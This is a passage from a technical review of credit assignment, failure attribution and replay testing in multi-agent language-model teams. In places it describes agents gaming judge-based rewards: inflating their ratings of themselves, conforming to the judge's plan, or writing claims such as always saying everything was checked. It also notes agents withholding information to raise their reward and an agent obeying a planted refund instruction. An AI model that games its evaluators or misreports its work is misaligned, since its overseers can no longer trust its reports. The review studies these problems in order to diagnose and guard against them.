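The grid-world agents in LLM-MCA can't write persuasive text, so its experiments don't test this kind of gaming, but Nagpal et al. noticed a related problem. The judge often seemed to have its own plan for dividing the work. When an agent departed from that plan, its credit fell sharply, which made training unstable. Agents can therefore earn credit by following the judge's plan even if another approach works better. He et al. similarly acknowledge that their judge may be wrong about actions that make sense only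 in a particular app.

CollabUIAgents looks more exposed to gaming, because its agents write text and the judge has no information about whether the task succeeded. Its agents completed more tasks after training, so any gaming did not outweigh the benefit. But the training was short and the judge was much stronger than the agents, so the result is little guide to long training against a judge of similar ability. LangMARL optimizes less strongly against its judge, because it does not update the agents' parameters to raise their scores. People can also read the revised instructions and remove a line such as "Always say that you have checked everything."

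### Tying the credit to a checked result

One safeguard is to let an external check set most of the reward and allow the judge only a small adjustment. Li and colleagues, who developed CCPO, also proposed a method of this kind called SEPO. It avoids the extra answers that CCPO needs for removal credit. The judges are the agents themselves. After the Thinker and the Solver work on a mathematics problem, each rates itself and its partner on a fixed scale. SEPO combines the two ratings of each agent into a score, then divides that score by the sum of both agents' scores to get the agent's share. An external verifier checks the answer, and the rewards are

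after a right answer: 1 + 0.2 × (share − average share)

after a wrong answer: −1 − 0.2 × (share − average share)

The average is taken over the same agent's shares in other attempts at the problem. If the Thinker's share is 0.6 and its average is 0.5, it gets 1.02 for a right answer and −1.02 for a wrong one, so a larger share increases both the credit for success and the blame for failure.

Shares lie between 0 and 1, so the adjustment cannot exceed 0.2. The lowest reward for a right answer is 0.8 and the highest for a wrong one is −0.8, so a wrong answer never gets a higher reward than a right one, however flattering the ratings. The agents also gain nothing by doubling every rating, because the shares stay the same.

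The limit is weaker than it looks, however, because the optimizer normalizes the rewards afterwards. Suppose all four attempts at a problem succeed, and the Thinker's shares are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Its rewards are 1.02, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98. Under shared reward, this group would provide no training signal. If the optimizer divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, the advantages become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. These advantages come entirely from the ratings, and making the 0.2 smaller would not shrink them. Moonshot's approach of subtracting the average without dividing would keep the first and last advantages at +0.02 and −0.02. A developer could also discard groups in which every attempt had the same result.

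Agents that usually succeed have a reason to overclaim, too. If a pair gets 87% of its answers right, an agent that raises its share by 0.1 gains 0.02 in 87% of attempts and loses 0.02 in the other 13%, for an average gain of about 0.015 before normalization. Training can reinforce this if it covers the text in which the agents write their ratings. The verifier cannot correct it, because a right answer does not show which agent deserved the larger share. And if the verifier is poor, the agents divide credit for bad work, as they would if the shop's test suite did not test refunds and so passed the broken repair.

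SEPO showed no clear benefit over shared reward. In 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, it scored higher in six, the same in six and lower in three. The average gain was 0.2 percentage points. The largest gain was 10 points (four problems) and the largest loss was 7.5 points (three problems), both on a benchmark of 40 problems. Each figure comes from a single training run. Li and colleagues warn that agents' ratings of themselves and each other can be noisy or exploitable, but they did not test whether their trained agents had learned to inflate these ratings.

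## Finding the agent at fault from the written record

When a deployed team fails, a developer has to decide what to repair, often from the log alone. Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Language models acting as judges now do this much better than in 2025, but on some of the benchmarks used to measure them, guesses made without reading the log can also earn credit.

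### What goes wrong in agent teams

An ordinary program usually stops with an error message where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a language-model agent can carry on fluently after a bad decision whose effects appear many steps later. The review summarizes MAST, a taxonomy by Mert Cemri and colleagues that sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 modes, based on more than 1,600 logs. The modes cover flaws in system design, breakdowns in coordination and poor checking of the result. According to the review, design flaws and coordination breakdowns do as much harm as the mistakes of individual models.

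The shop's failed repair involves all three kinds of problem. The harness gave the solver the brief but not the planner's notes, the brief lost the refund warning, and the checker tested only the sales report. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) notes that MAST's labels, which come from a mix of human and automated work, describe whole runs. They can help a developer anticipate common problems, but they don't identify the step that went wrong in a particular run.

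### Three ways to read a log

Who&When, the first benchmark for that task, appeared in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. Software assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, which average about 9 steps. People designed the teams in the other 58, which average about 52 steps.

Experts read each log and marked one agent as at fault and one step as decisive. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the shop's run, that step is the planner's brief. An expert working from a log has to imagine how the other agents would have responded to the correction.

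The benchmark came with three methods for a language model to do the same job. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log one step at a time and stops when it reaches what it identifies as the decisive error. In the halving method, it picks the half of the log that it judges to contain the error, then repeats this within that half until one step remains. For a log of 50 steps, the all-at-once method takes one call to the model, the step-by-step method takes up to 50, and the halving method takes about six.

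Each method has a weakness. A model that reads the whole record at once must find one line in a long text. A model that reads step by step can't see what a suspicious step led to, and one false alarm ends its search. A model that repeatedly halves the record can't recover if it once picks the wrong half. The best results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% in identifying the step.

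*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three methods with newer models, alongside several later methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all 184 runs with GLM-5.2 as the judge.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 46.7 | 68.5 |
| Step by step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 41.3 | 60.9 |
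| Halving | 54.9 | 31.5 | 44.6 | 60.9 |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8 | 43.5 | 51.6 | 65.2 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 57.1 | 71.7 |

ErrorProbe works backwards from visible symptoms. DeFA first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what they affected, and prompts the model to identify which correction would have made the run succeed.

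In one Who&When run, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in that table, and at step 19 the team reported that two rankings had five films in common instead of six. DeFA correctly attributed the error to step 16, because the table from step 12 contained the missing film.

Reading the whole record at once often gets close to the right step without hitting it. DeFA is far better at finding the exact step, but its lead almost disappears when an answer within three steps counts as correct. That standard is too loose for the shorter runs. In a run of nine steps, guessing the middle one would count as correct if the error were at any step except the first or last.

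Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from better models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models by asking them directly, without an elaborate method like DeFA. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step at fault in 52.4% of the shorter runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the longer ones. These percentages appear to come from 63 shorter runs and 28 longer ones, so one more correct answer on the longer runs would add 3.6 points.

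Small models may also detect more than they report. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters found the faulty step in 12.7% of the shorter runs when it read step by step, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations found it in 47.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model has information about the error that it does not use in its answer. But the classifier learned from Who&When's labels, so it may also have learned where in a run those labels usually fall.

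*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger reader of internal activations on a separate collection of about 2,500 runs. This reader beat the strongest earlier method in the paper's comparison by 5.65 points on Who&When's shorter runs and 9.19 points on the longer ones.

### Benchmarks with injected errors and fuller logs

Expert labels take time to produce. Annotators for a later project by In and colleagues spent an average of 31 minutes on each run by a hand-designed team. *Who&When Pro* avoids this work by creating failures whose cause is already known. It replays the opening of a successful run exactly, injects an error at the next step and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs on tasks from 26 benchmarks.

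Scores are much higher here. On 300 of the text runs, GLM-5.2 found the exact step in 69.7% when it read the whole run at once, compared with 17.9% on Who&When. DeFA found it in 80.3%. In the 89 runs where Deng and colleagues scored the agent, DeFA named the right one in 85.4%. It classified the type of error correctly only 41.0% of the time. *Fine-MFA* (November 2026) reported that current models still have substantial difficulty with agents that also work with images.

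The higher scores may partly reflect more reliable labels, but an injected error can also be easier to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step without seeing any other. In ALFAgent, a text-game system in the benchmark, the classifier picked the right step in all 311 runs, even though it should struggle with an error such as declaring a book ready to be put away when an earlier step shows that the agent hasn't found it. GPT-4.1, reading whole runs, scored 58.8% on ALFAgent. In another system, smolagents, the classifier was right 95.2% of the time.

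ALFAgent's logs contain an even simpler clue. The agent's written reasoning stops after the injected error in 310 of the 311 runs, so picking the last step with any reasoning is almost always right. Models fine-tuned on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but they lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Among models prompted without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 lost only 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. The clue therefore explains the fine-tuned models' scores much better than the prompted models' scores.

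Another benchmark, AFTraj, contains both injected and natural failures. A word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 each got 50.3% right overall, but the classifier did better on injected failures (65.7% to 48.1%) and GPT-4.1 did better on natural ones (54.5% to 20.0%). The result on natural failures is more relevant to a developer diagnosing a real failure, although it covers only 55 runs.

The number of injected failures may also overstate how much independent evidence they provide, because errors injected after the same successful opening are closely related tests. *CatchBench* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro partly because the latter's published documentation doesn't identify which failures share an opening.

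TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), uses naturally occurring failures and provides much fuller logs. It contains 380 runs from three agent systems, 220 of them failures, with everything needed to run the systems again. According to *ReplayRCA* (2026), TraceElephant showed that full logs and reproducible environments improve attribution. In the shop's run, for example, if the log contained only the messages between agents, nobody could tell whether the planner had missed the refund problem or had found it and left it out of the brief.

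### Guessing the last step

A judge can guess a label from its position as well as from its wording. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, October 2026) reports how well a judge can do without reading the log. Its collection of runs, SILENT-Bench, builds on τ-bench, where a single agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer. A run succeeds if the agent leaves the database in the right state. Often the agent gives up and politely passes the customer to a human, with no error message.

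In three groups of runs dominated by such omissions, a rule that always blamed the last step was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. No method in the main comparison did better on these groups. A judge using GPT-4o tended to choose an earlier cause instead.

The labelling rule accounts for much of this result. SILENT-Bench labels a step decisive if it makes the goal unreachable. To find such a step, Naagarajan and Streif go back to each point in a failed run, apply the correct database changes from there and check whether the right final state is still reachable. If the agent only stopped too soon, the goal stays reachable throughout and no step qualifies, so the label goes to the point where the agent stopped, usually at or near the end.

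This check could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. On 38 confirmed failures from a related set of runs, the best rule based on position was right 44.2% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 42.5% of the time, because many runs were very short.

The check looks for an action that nobody can undo, not the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run, so failures outside this low share can still have a cause. The shop's solver could have reversed its change to the shared function right up to the end, so by this test the shop's run has no decisive step, even though the brief clearly misled the solver. The share also depends heavily on the setting. It was 2.3% for retail tasks in SILENT-Bench, 7.6% for a coding agent and 87.4% for telecoms tasks in a newer version of τ-bench.

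Some apparent errors by judges are disagreements about definitions. When Naagarajan and Streif told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that if the agent had stopped early it should name the point where the agent gave up, the judge's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one group of runs and from 5% to 31% on another. The last-step rule was still more accurate, at 88% and 67%.

A developer also has to know that a run failed before looking for the cause, and the written record may not show the failure. Because success depends on the database, a successful run and one with an omission can end with the same polite handover. Mistral-Small-24B classified 99% of the runs as failures, and ranking runs by the probability it gave to failure worked no better than chance. The agent's internal activations were a better signal. They were more unusual in the failed run than in the successful one in 79% of pairs,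 compared with 64% for ranking by log length.

Even that signal would produce many false alarms in ordinary use. A detector that combined activations with other signals caught about 63% of failures at a setting that also flagged 10% of successful runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs failed, it would correctly flag about 32 runs and wrongly flag 95, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

### What remains after the correction

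Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how much a method improves on the best guess from position alone:

gain = method's step accuracy − accuracy of the best position rule

Each position rule guesses the same step every time, either the first, the middle or the last. The best rule is chosen on half of the runs and scored on the other half, so that a lucky choice isn't rewarded, and this is repeated with many different splits. A further test checks whether chance could explain the gain.

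In the study's own runs on agent logs, no method passed after correction for the number of comparisons. Six combinations of a judge and a set of mathematical solutions did pass, so the test does not reject every method. Several published systems also keep a clear advantage on Who&When. The table shows their step accuracy and gain in percentage points. The best position rule scores 15.9% on the automatically assembled teams and 12.1% on the hand-designed ones. *AgenTracer* is a small model trained partly on failures that its developers labelled by rerunning them.

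| Method | Teams | Exact step (%) | Gain | Clear advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | automatic | 51.6 | +35.7 | yes |
| *AgenTracer*, told the right answer | automatic | 42.9 | +27.0 | yes |
| CORRECT | automatic | 38.1 | +22.2 | yes |
| *AgenTracer*, not told the answer | automatic | 37.3 | +21.4 | yes |
| Best original Who&When result | automatic | 25.4 | +9.5 | no |
| CHIEF | hand-designed | 29.3 | +17.2 | yes |
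| RAFFLES | hand-designed | 27.6 | +15.5 | yes |
| *AgenTracer* | hand-designed | 20.7 | +8.6 | no |
| CORRECT | hand-designed | 17.2 | +5.1 | no |
| Best original Who&When result | hand-designed | 8.6 | −3.4 | no |

The original results here are the best for each kind of team, so they don't average to the overall 14.2%. For hand-designed teams, the best original result was worse than always guessing the last step. The results for CHIEF and RAFFLES on those teams are only moderately strong evidence, because there are 58 runs and the lower end of each estimated gain is about two points.

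Guessing the same step every time is a harder baseline to beat if that step can be any step. Always choosing the second step is right 26.0% of the time for the automatic teams, slightly better than the best original result. Using the best fixed step for each kind of team would score about 22% over all 184 runs. DeFA scores 52.7%, about 31 points higher, so it is clearly using information from the logs. GLM-5.2, reading all at once, scores 17.9%, which is worse than the fixed guesses.

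Diagnoses can also be useful even if they often get the exact step wrong. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system called Trace2Skill, which turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the system's usual process. This is encouraging because, as Qi and colleagues observe, existing teams rarely turn a diagnosis into a change in how they work.

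### Whether there is a single culprit

Most of these scores assume that each failed run has one decisive step, but many runs contain several mistakes. In TRAIL, a benchmark of real agent logs that Naagarajan and Streif examined, 81% of the 143 runs have more than one marked error, and the average is four.

All three agents made mistakes, and the shop's run would probably have succeeded if any one of them had not. Under the usual definition, the planner is at fault because its mistake came first, but making the first mistake doesn't make an agent most at fault.

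A run with two independent mistakes may have no decisive step. If the solver breaks refunds and also misspells a column name in the sales report, the hidden tests would still fail after correcting either mistake alone. Jin and colleagues describe the earliest decisive step as unique by definition, but this is true only when correcting a single step would have made the run succeed.

The checker's share of the blame, like the solver's, depends on what the developer expects of it. Approving the broken repair was a serious failure if the checker's job is to catch other agents' mistakes, but the fault lies earlier if its job is only to run the tests that the solver suggests. Even a log of every message may not settle this. The agent most at fault also may not be the best one to change. Telling the checker to test every program that uses a changed function could prevent this failure and others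 that start with a different mistake.

In and colleagues studied such disagreements with MP-Bench, a set of 289 logs. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure, explained why and described what the agent should have done. All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them had marked. Two marked another 27.8%, and just one marked the remaining 56.1%. In and colleagues give the example of a task where one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

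Experts disagree about which steps are faulty, but they probably disagree less about the decisive step than these figures suggest. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so one who noted every flaw would differ from one who noted only serious mistakes, even if both agreed on the main cause. Some marks made by only one expert may also be errors.

MP-Bench scores a judge by how well it ranks the suspect steps. Steps that more experts marked count for more, and a step counts for less the further down the judge's list it appears:

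score = Σ (weight of the step at rank k / log₂(k + 1)) / the same sum for the ideal ranking

Suppose all three experts mark the brief and two mark the solver's edit. If each step's weight is the number of experts who marked it, the ideal ranking scores 3 / 1 + 2 / 1.585 = 4.26. A judge that reverses the two steps gets 2 / 1 + 3 / 1.585 = 3.89, for a normalized score of 3.89 / 4.26 = 0.91. The same judge would get zero on a test that accepted only the brief as the first choice.

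Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-designed teams and 0.79 on automatically designed ones, using a version of the score that counts the top five steps and gives extra weight to agreement. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that earlier poor results came from the benchmarks, not from a lack of ability in the models. That goes too far, because the ranking task is more forgiving and they compared the models' rankings only with random ones, not with rankings based on position.

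Their case for listing several suspects is stronger. Who&When Pro accepts more than one answer for some runs. In and colleagues also found that combining lists from three different models worked better than asking one model three times, with scores of up to 0.50 and 0.82. For the shop, such a list could include the brief, the unchecked function and the missing refund test, and the developer could fix all three.

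## Testing blame by replaying the run

A developer can test each suspected cause of a failure by replay, which means restoring the run to an earlier state, changing the suspected cause and letting the run continue. If the changed runs succeed more often than unchanged ones, that cause contributed to the failure.

### Cause and coincidence in a transcript

Suppose a judge reads 100 failed runs by the shop's team and finds that the checker tested only the sales report in 80 of them. Poor checking could be the main cause, but if the checker tested just as little in 80 of 100 successful runs, the habit doesn't explain why some runs failed and others succeeded. Comparing failures with successes helps, but harder tasks can still distort the comparison, as in the earlier example of the orchestrator's helper.

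Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that no label assigned from a finished transcript can distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. One of their examples is MAST, whose developers found that failures of checking were also common in successful runs.

The argument is strongest for claims about what an agent would have done, because agents are less predictable than ordinary programs. Anyone who reads the shop's code can work out that the solver's edit breaks refunds, but it is harder to be sure that the solver would have made the right repair if the brief had mentioned refunds.

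### One intervention, step by step

To test the brief, the developer restores the run to just before the planner wrote it, as C3 does in training. The developer then substitutes a brief that contains the refund warning, and the solver and checker continue without further help. One continuation proves little because the agents' outputs are partly random, so the developer runs five. As a control, the developer runs five more from the same state with the original brief.

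Suppose the repair passes the hidden tests four times with the warning and once without it:

effect of the change = 4/5 − 1/5 = 60 percentage points

Without the control, the new brief would seem to account for 80 points. Even the 60 points are weak evidence, since they come from a single failure. If the warning made no difference, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least four of the five passes came from runs with the warning. A developer needs more continuations or an average over many failures.

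Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much results vary by chance in teams built with three common frameworks. They reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. They also restarted 536 failed runs from the beginning without guidance, and 6.9% succeeded within three attempts. In one of these failed runs, the task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. A rerun produced the accepted answer, 30%, but included a note that the figure was based on general historical patterns because the observations were missing. A developer who had changed something before that rerun could easily have credited the change with the success.

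A single targeted intervention, in which a judge picked a suspicious step and supplied an instruction suited to the problem, repaired 20.2% of the failures. Intervening at a random step repaired 3.7%, and at the last step 1.3%. The random-step and last-step interventions also lacked the judge's advice, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right step.

### What different methods change

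*AgenTracer* gets some of its training labels by correcting failed runs one step at a time. A model that has the right answer replaces the first step of a failed run, and the team continues from there. If the run still fails, the model tries the second step, and so on until a run succeeds. The last step replaced becomes the label. This search, together with errors injected into successful runs, produced more than 2,000 labelled failures.

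The search closely follows the definition of a decisive step, but it doesn't repeat runs or use a control. Suppose a run has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck after any restart, and the true decisive step is the 20th. The search has 19 earlier chances to succeed by luck, so it would pick too early a step 62% of the time. A correction could also leak part of the answer, although the search's developers designed the corrections not to reveal the full solution. The labels are still useful, since feedback from the model trained on them improved existing teams' scores by 4.8% to 14.2%.

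In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a model to pick suspects from the log, then test them. They reviewed 29 runs from Who&When and considered the human label uncertain in 14. In nine of those 14, the agents had tried the task several times under different plans, and each attempt could have its own mistake. DoVer therefore splits a run wherever the agents make a new plan. For each attempt, it picks a suspect and rewrites either the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to a sub-agent. The agents then continue from that point three times.

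These continuations succeeded 17.6% to 27.5% of the time on web research tasks and 49% of the time on mathematics. Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction at least twice but make little or no progress. In one set of 99 attempts, they validated 16 diagnoses, partly validated 5 and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the instruction. One instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the browsing agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer could repair three of the inconclusive cases.

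DoVer doesn't also continue the run from the same point with the original message for comparison, so some of its successes may be luck. A refuted diagnosis may still be right, since a different correction at the same step might have worked. Because DoVer edits only what the orchestrator writes, it can repair a run without establishing which agent was at fault. In one run, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. A better instruction might save that run, but the browsing agent still handled the original one poorly.

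*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a replay to revise the diagnosis. It picks a suspect step, applies a repair written for that diagnosis and lets the agent continue. A change from failure to success counts as evidence that the suspect step caused the failure. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the repair is a message added to the recorded conversation, and the experiments include placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step. These controls are valuable because any extra message might prompt an agent to look again. On four benchmarks, REFLECT located errors more accurately than the other methods that used the same model.

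The main test in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) restores the run to just before a step, redraws the step by having the same model choose again without correction, and measures how often the run still fails. Suppose a customer-support agent reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it and issues the refund. If the agent decides on a refund in 60% of replays, redrawing the decision lowers the failure rate from 100% to 60%. Redrawing the lookup has the same effect, because the agent then has to decide again. Redrawing the call that issues the refund changes nothing, because the agent has already decided. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which redrawing still makes a detectable difference, which here is the decision.

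Whether an effect is detectable depends on the number of continuations, so more runs could reveal a small effect at a later step and move the blame there. The rule can also pick a different step from the usual definition of a decisive step, which picks the earliest correction that works. In the shop's run, suppose the solver would sometimes make the right repair if it tried again, but the checker would approve the broken one every time. Shah's rule blames the solver, while the usual definition blames the planner. More replays can't resolve this difference, because the two rules define blame differently.

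For failures that need two mistakes, Shah estimates Shapley values. In one simulated run, each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time, and the run fails only if both do. Redrawing both steps of a failed run lowers the failure rate by 91 points, from 100% to 9%. The exact Shapley value is 45.5 points for each step, and Shah's estimates were 44 and 45. Shah checked the method's accuracy only on simulated systems of this kind.

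Some failures have no single turning point. *Before the Fall* compares the chance of failure partway through a run with the chance at the start. Of 25 runs in which tool-using agents failed naturally, 13 had a point from which failure became more likely. Five were already likely to fail at the start, and seven gave unstable results.

### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

*ReplayRCA*, a benchmark from October 2026, scores a diagnosis by the effect of its correction, using the same comparison as in the shop example. Its tasks come from a simulated online retailer, where a worker agent reads policies and orders, issues refunds, sends emails and adjusts stock. A program checks the final state. The benchmark includes only repeatable failures, meaning that the worker failed at least two of three fresh attempts and succeeded at most once in five continuations from its own first irreversible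 action. The 62 failures that met these conditions average 66 steps.

A diagnosing model is given the whole run, is told that it failed, and chooses one step and a replacement action for it. The worker then continues five times from the replacement and, as a control, five times from its original action. Of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7 scored highest. Its corrections led to success in 55.8% of continuations, compared with 4.5% for the controls, a difference of 51.3 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with a difference of 32.3 points.

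These scores don't give a reliable ranking. Each is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, and none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The scores also depend on reasoning effort. The Claude models ran below their highest setting, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to 47.4 points at the highest.

In the control, which restarted the worker from a random step with its own original action, the worker succeeded 27.7% of the time. This is above the limit for selecting failures, probably because many random steps come before the first irreversible action and leave the worker more to redo. A benchmark without a control would have given substantial credit for restarts that changed nothing.

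One failure shows how much the exact correction matters. The worker sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email, and after each rewrite the worker succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five controls. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount at step 42. All five continuations failed, while three of five controls succeeded, so this correction scored −60 points. A test that accepted answers within one step would have counted both choices as correct.

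Always blaming the last step worked well on some labelled benchmarks but does much worse here. When GPT-6.1 Sol could choose its action but had to take it at the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. It still repaired some runs, because some failed runs were missing only a final action.

A correction can work without fixing the original cause of the failure. If a worker skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a model can repair the run by making the worker read the policy or by paying the right amount. The second repair does part of the worker's job and leaves the earlier mistake uncorrected. Similarly, replay might confirm that the run would be saved either by adding the warning to the shop's brief or by having the checker test refunds, but that wouldn't settle how to divide the blame.

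Each run in *ReplayRCA* has a single worker agent, which limits what the results show about teams. Without handoffs, the benchmark can't test whether a model can find the message that lost information or tell one agent's mistake from another's. The benchmark also discards free-text reasons and shortens other text so that the diagnosing model can't send advice to the worker. This prevents a model from getting a high score by explaining the whole task, but the shop's run needed such advice, in the form of a sentence about refunds. The failures are also not very varied, since 41 of the 62 come from one worker model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

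### Explaining a failure and preventing one

The benchmark also has a live test, in which a supervising model sees each irreversible action in a run, such as a refund, before it happens. The model can replace one action per run, and it isn't told whether the run will fail. The test mixes the 62 failing runs with 25 successful ones. Four models took both tests, and the table gives their points of repair above the control on the 62 failures.

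| Model | After the fact | Live | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 | −23 to −5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 | −14 to +6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 | −10 to +7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 | −8 to +14 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures after the fact but was the weakest of the five live supervisors. Another supervisor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 43.5 even though it is a small open-weight model. It had also produced most of the failures when it worked without extended reasoning.

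GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early, and on failing runs 81% of its interventions made the worker read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The worker still had to make the later decision and could repeat its mistake. The restriction to irreversible actions doesn't explain the gap, because a live supervisor could also have chosen 90% of the steps that GPT-6.1 Sol chose after the fact.

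Only one of the four differences is statistically clear, so the results are weak evidence for a general gap between explaining failures and preventing them. They are still enough reason to test a supervisor on live runs before relying on it.

### Checking that the restored state is the same

Replay depends on restoring the run's saved state accurately. In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce reported a test of this in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states partway through runs, restored each one, and checked the copies by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. The hashes were identical. They then continued each run with a fixed program that retried any tool call that failed. The restored run diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 of them when the rate was 20%.

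The cause was the random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. A computer usually takes such numbers from a long fixed sequence, set by a starting value called a seed. The live run had already used part of the sequence, but the snapshot didn't record how much, so the restored run started at a different position and different calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 runs matched at both rates.

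Comparing restored copies with one another would have missed the problem, because all five copies of each state began at the same wrong position and so agreed in all 24 cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to publish a replay certificate, a measurement of how often restored runs agree with a separately executed reference run. They found no such measurement in the work on DoVer, REFLECT, Causal Agent Replay or Who&When Pro.

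The experiment shows that matching hashes can miss part of the state, but not that any published diagnosis is wrong. It involved no language model, and the final grade never changed, because the program kept retrying until it succeeded. An exact match also matters less when a developer compares averages. If the corrected runs and the controls start from the same restored state, the difference between their averages fairly measures the correction's effect in that state. The developer needs the certificate to apply the result to the original run. *ReplayRCA* avoids random tools. Its software repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches exactly before making a change.

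### Replay in real teams

A developer can reset the code that the shop's agents work on, but can't take back an email that has reached a customer. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. For web browsing tasks, *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model predict the outcome of a changed run instead of carrying it out, which brings back the guesswork that replay was supposed to remove. Even reading a web page may give a different result the second time. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia's interface returned a "too many requests" error, although it had answered normally in the original run.

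Models hosted by another company may give different outputs for the same request. Shah notes that rounding and the way a provider batches requests can change an answer even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one hosted model identical requests with the same seed, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. A model they served themselves reproduced the original reply in all 34 calls.

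A team can therefore behave differently when restarted from an identical point. Luan and colleagues reconstructed every step before the restart point exactly, but the original failure recurred in only 80.8% of replays. It recurred in 68.0% of full reruns. Most replays preserved only two or three steps. When they preserved at least nine, the difference in recurrence between replays and full reruns grew to 25.7 percentage points.

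Averaging over more continuations deals with this variation but takes more computation. For the 64-turn software repair in the earlier estimates, running five corrected continuations and five controls from every turn would take about 42 million tokens, compared with about 655,000 for testing one suspect turn near the middle. It makes sense to read the log first and replay only the most likely suspects, as DoVer and REFLECT do.

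Many systems don't save enough information to replay a run. Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published Who&When logs, which contain the agents' messages but not the state needed to resume, so they ran the tasks again and saved the state at each step. Adding this ability to two frameworks took considerable engineering. The researchers also left out teams whose agents work at the same time. Restoring such a team would require recovering each agent's unfinished work and any undelivered messages, and the messages might arrive in a different order after the restart. The largest teams, with hundreds of agents working in parallel, are therefore especially hard to replay.

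## How content is lost or altered between agents

The shop's failed repair began with a brief that left out the refund warning. Such gaps are common. Misalignment between agents accounts for over a third of team failures in MAST, as Zeng notes in *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026). Content can be lost when the sender writes the message or when the receiver reads it, and the two cases need different remedies.

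### What can go wrong in one handoff

A sender can usually pass on only a small part of what it found, so it has to guess what the receiver will need, and the shop's planner guessed wrong. Some omissions are deliberate. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 risks of agent teams. In one, an agent withholds or distorts information that only it has because doing so raises its own reward.

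A summary can cover the right subject and still lose the detail that matters. A solver told only to "take care with refunds" would know which program to check but not what would break. Rewording can also change the meaning without shortening the message. The planner found that the function stops at the beginning of the end date. If the wording in the brief had been "the function runs up to the end date", the solver could have assumed that day was included.

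A required format can cause an agent to omit information. Suppose the developer makes the planner fill in three fields: the file, the fault and the change. A warning about a different program fits none of them, so the planner may drop it. A fourth field for "other programs that use this code" would instead make the planner look for such programs. Well-chosen fields therefore serve as a checklist for the sender. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) reports that a structured handoff, with agents accountable for what they passed on, markedly improved accuracy over a simple pipeline.

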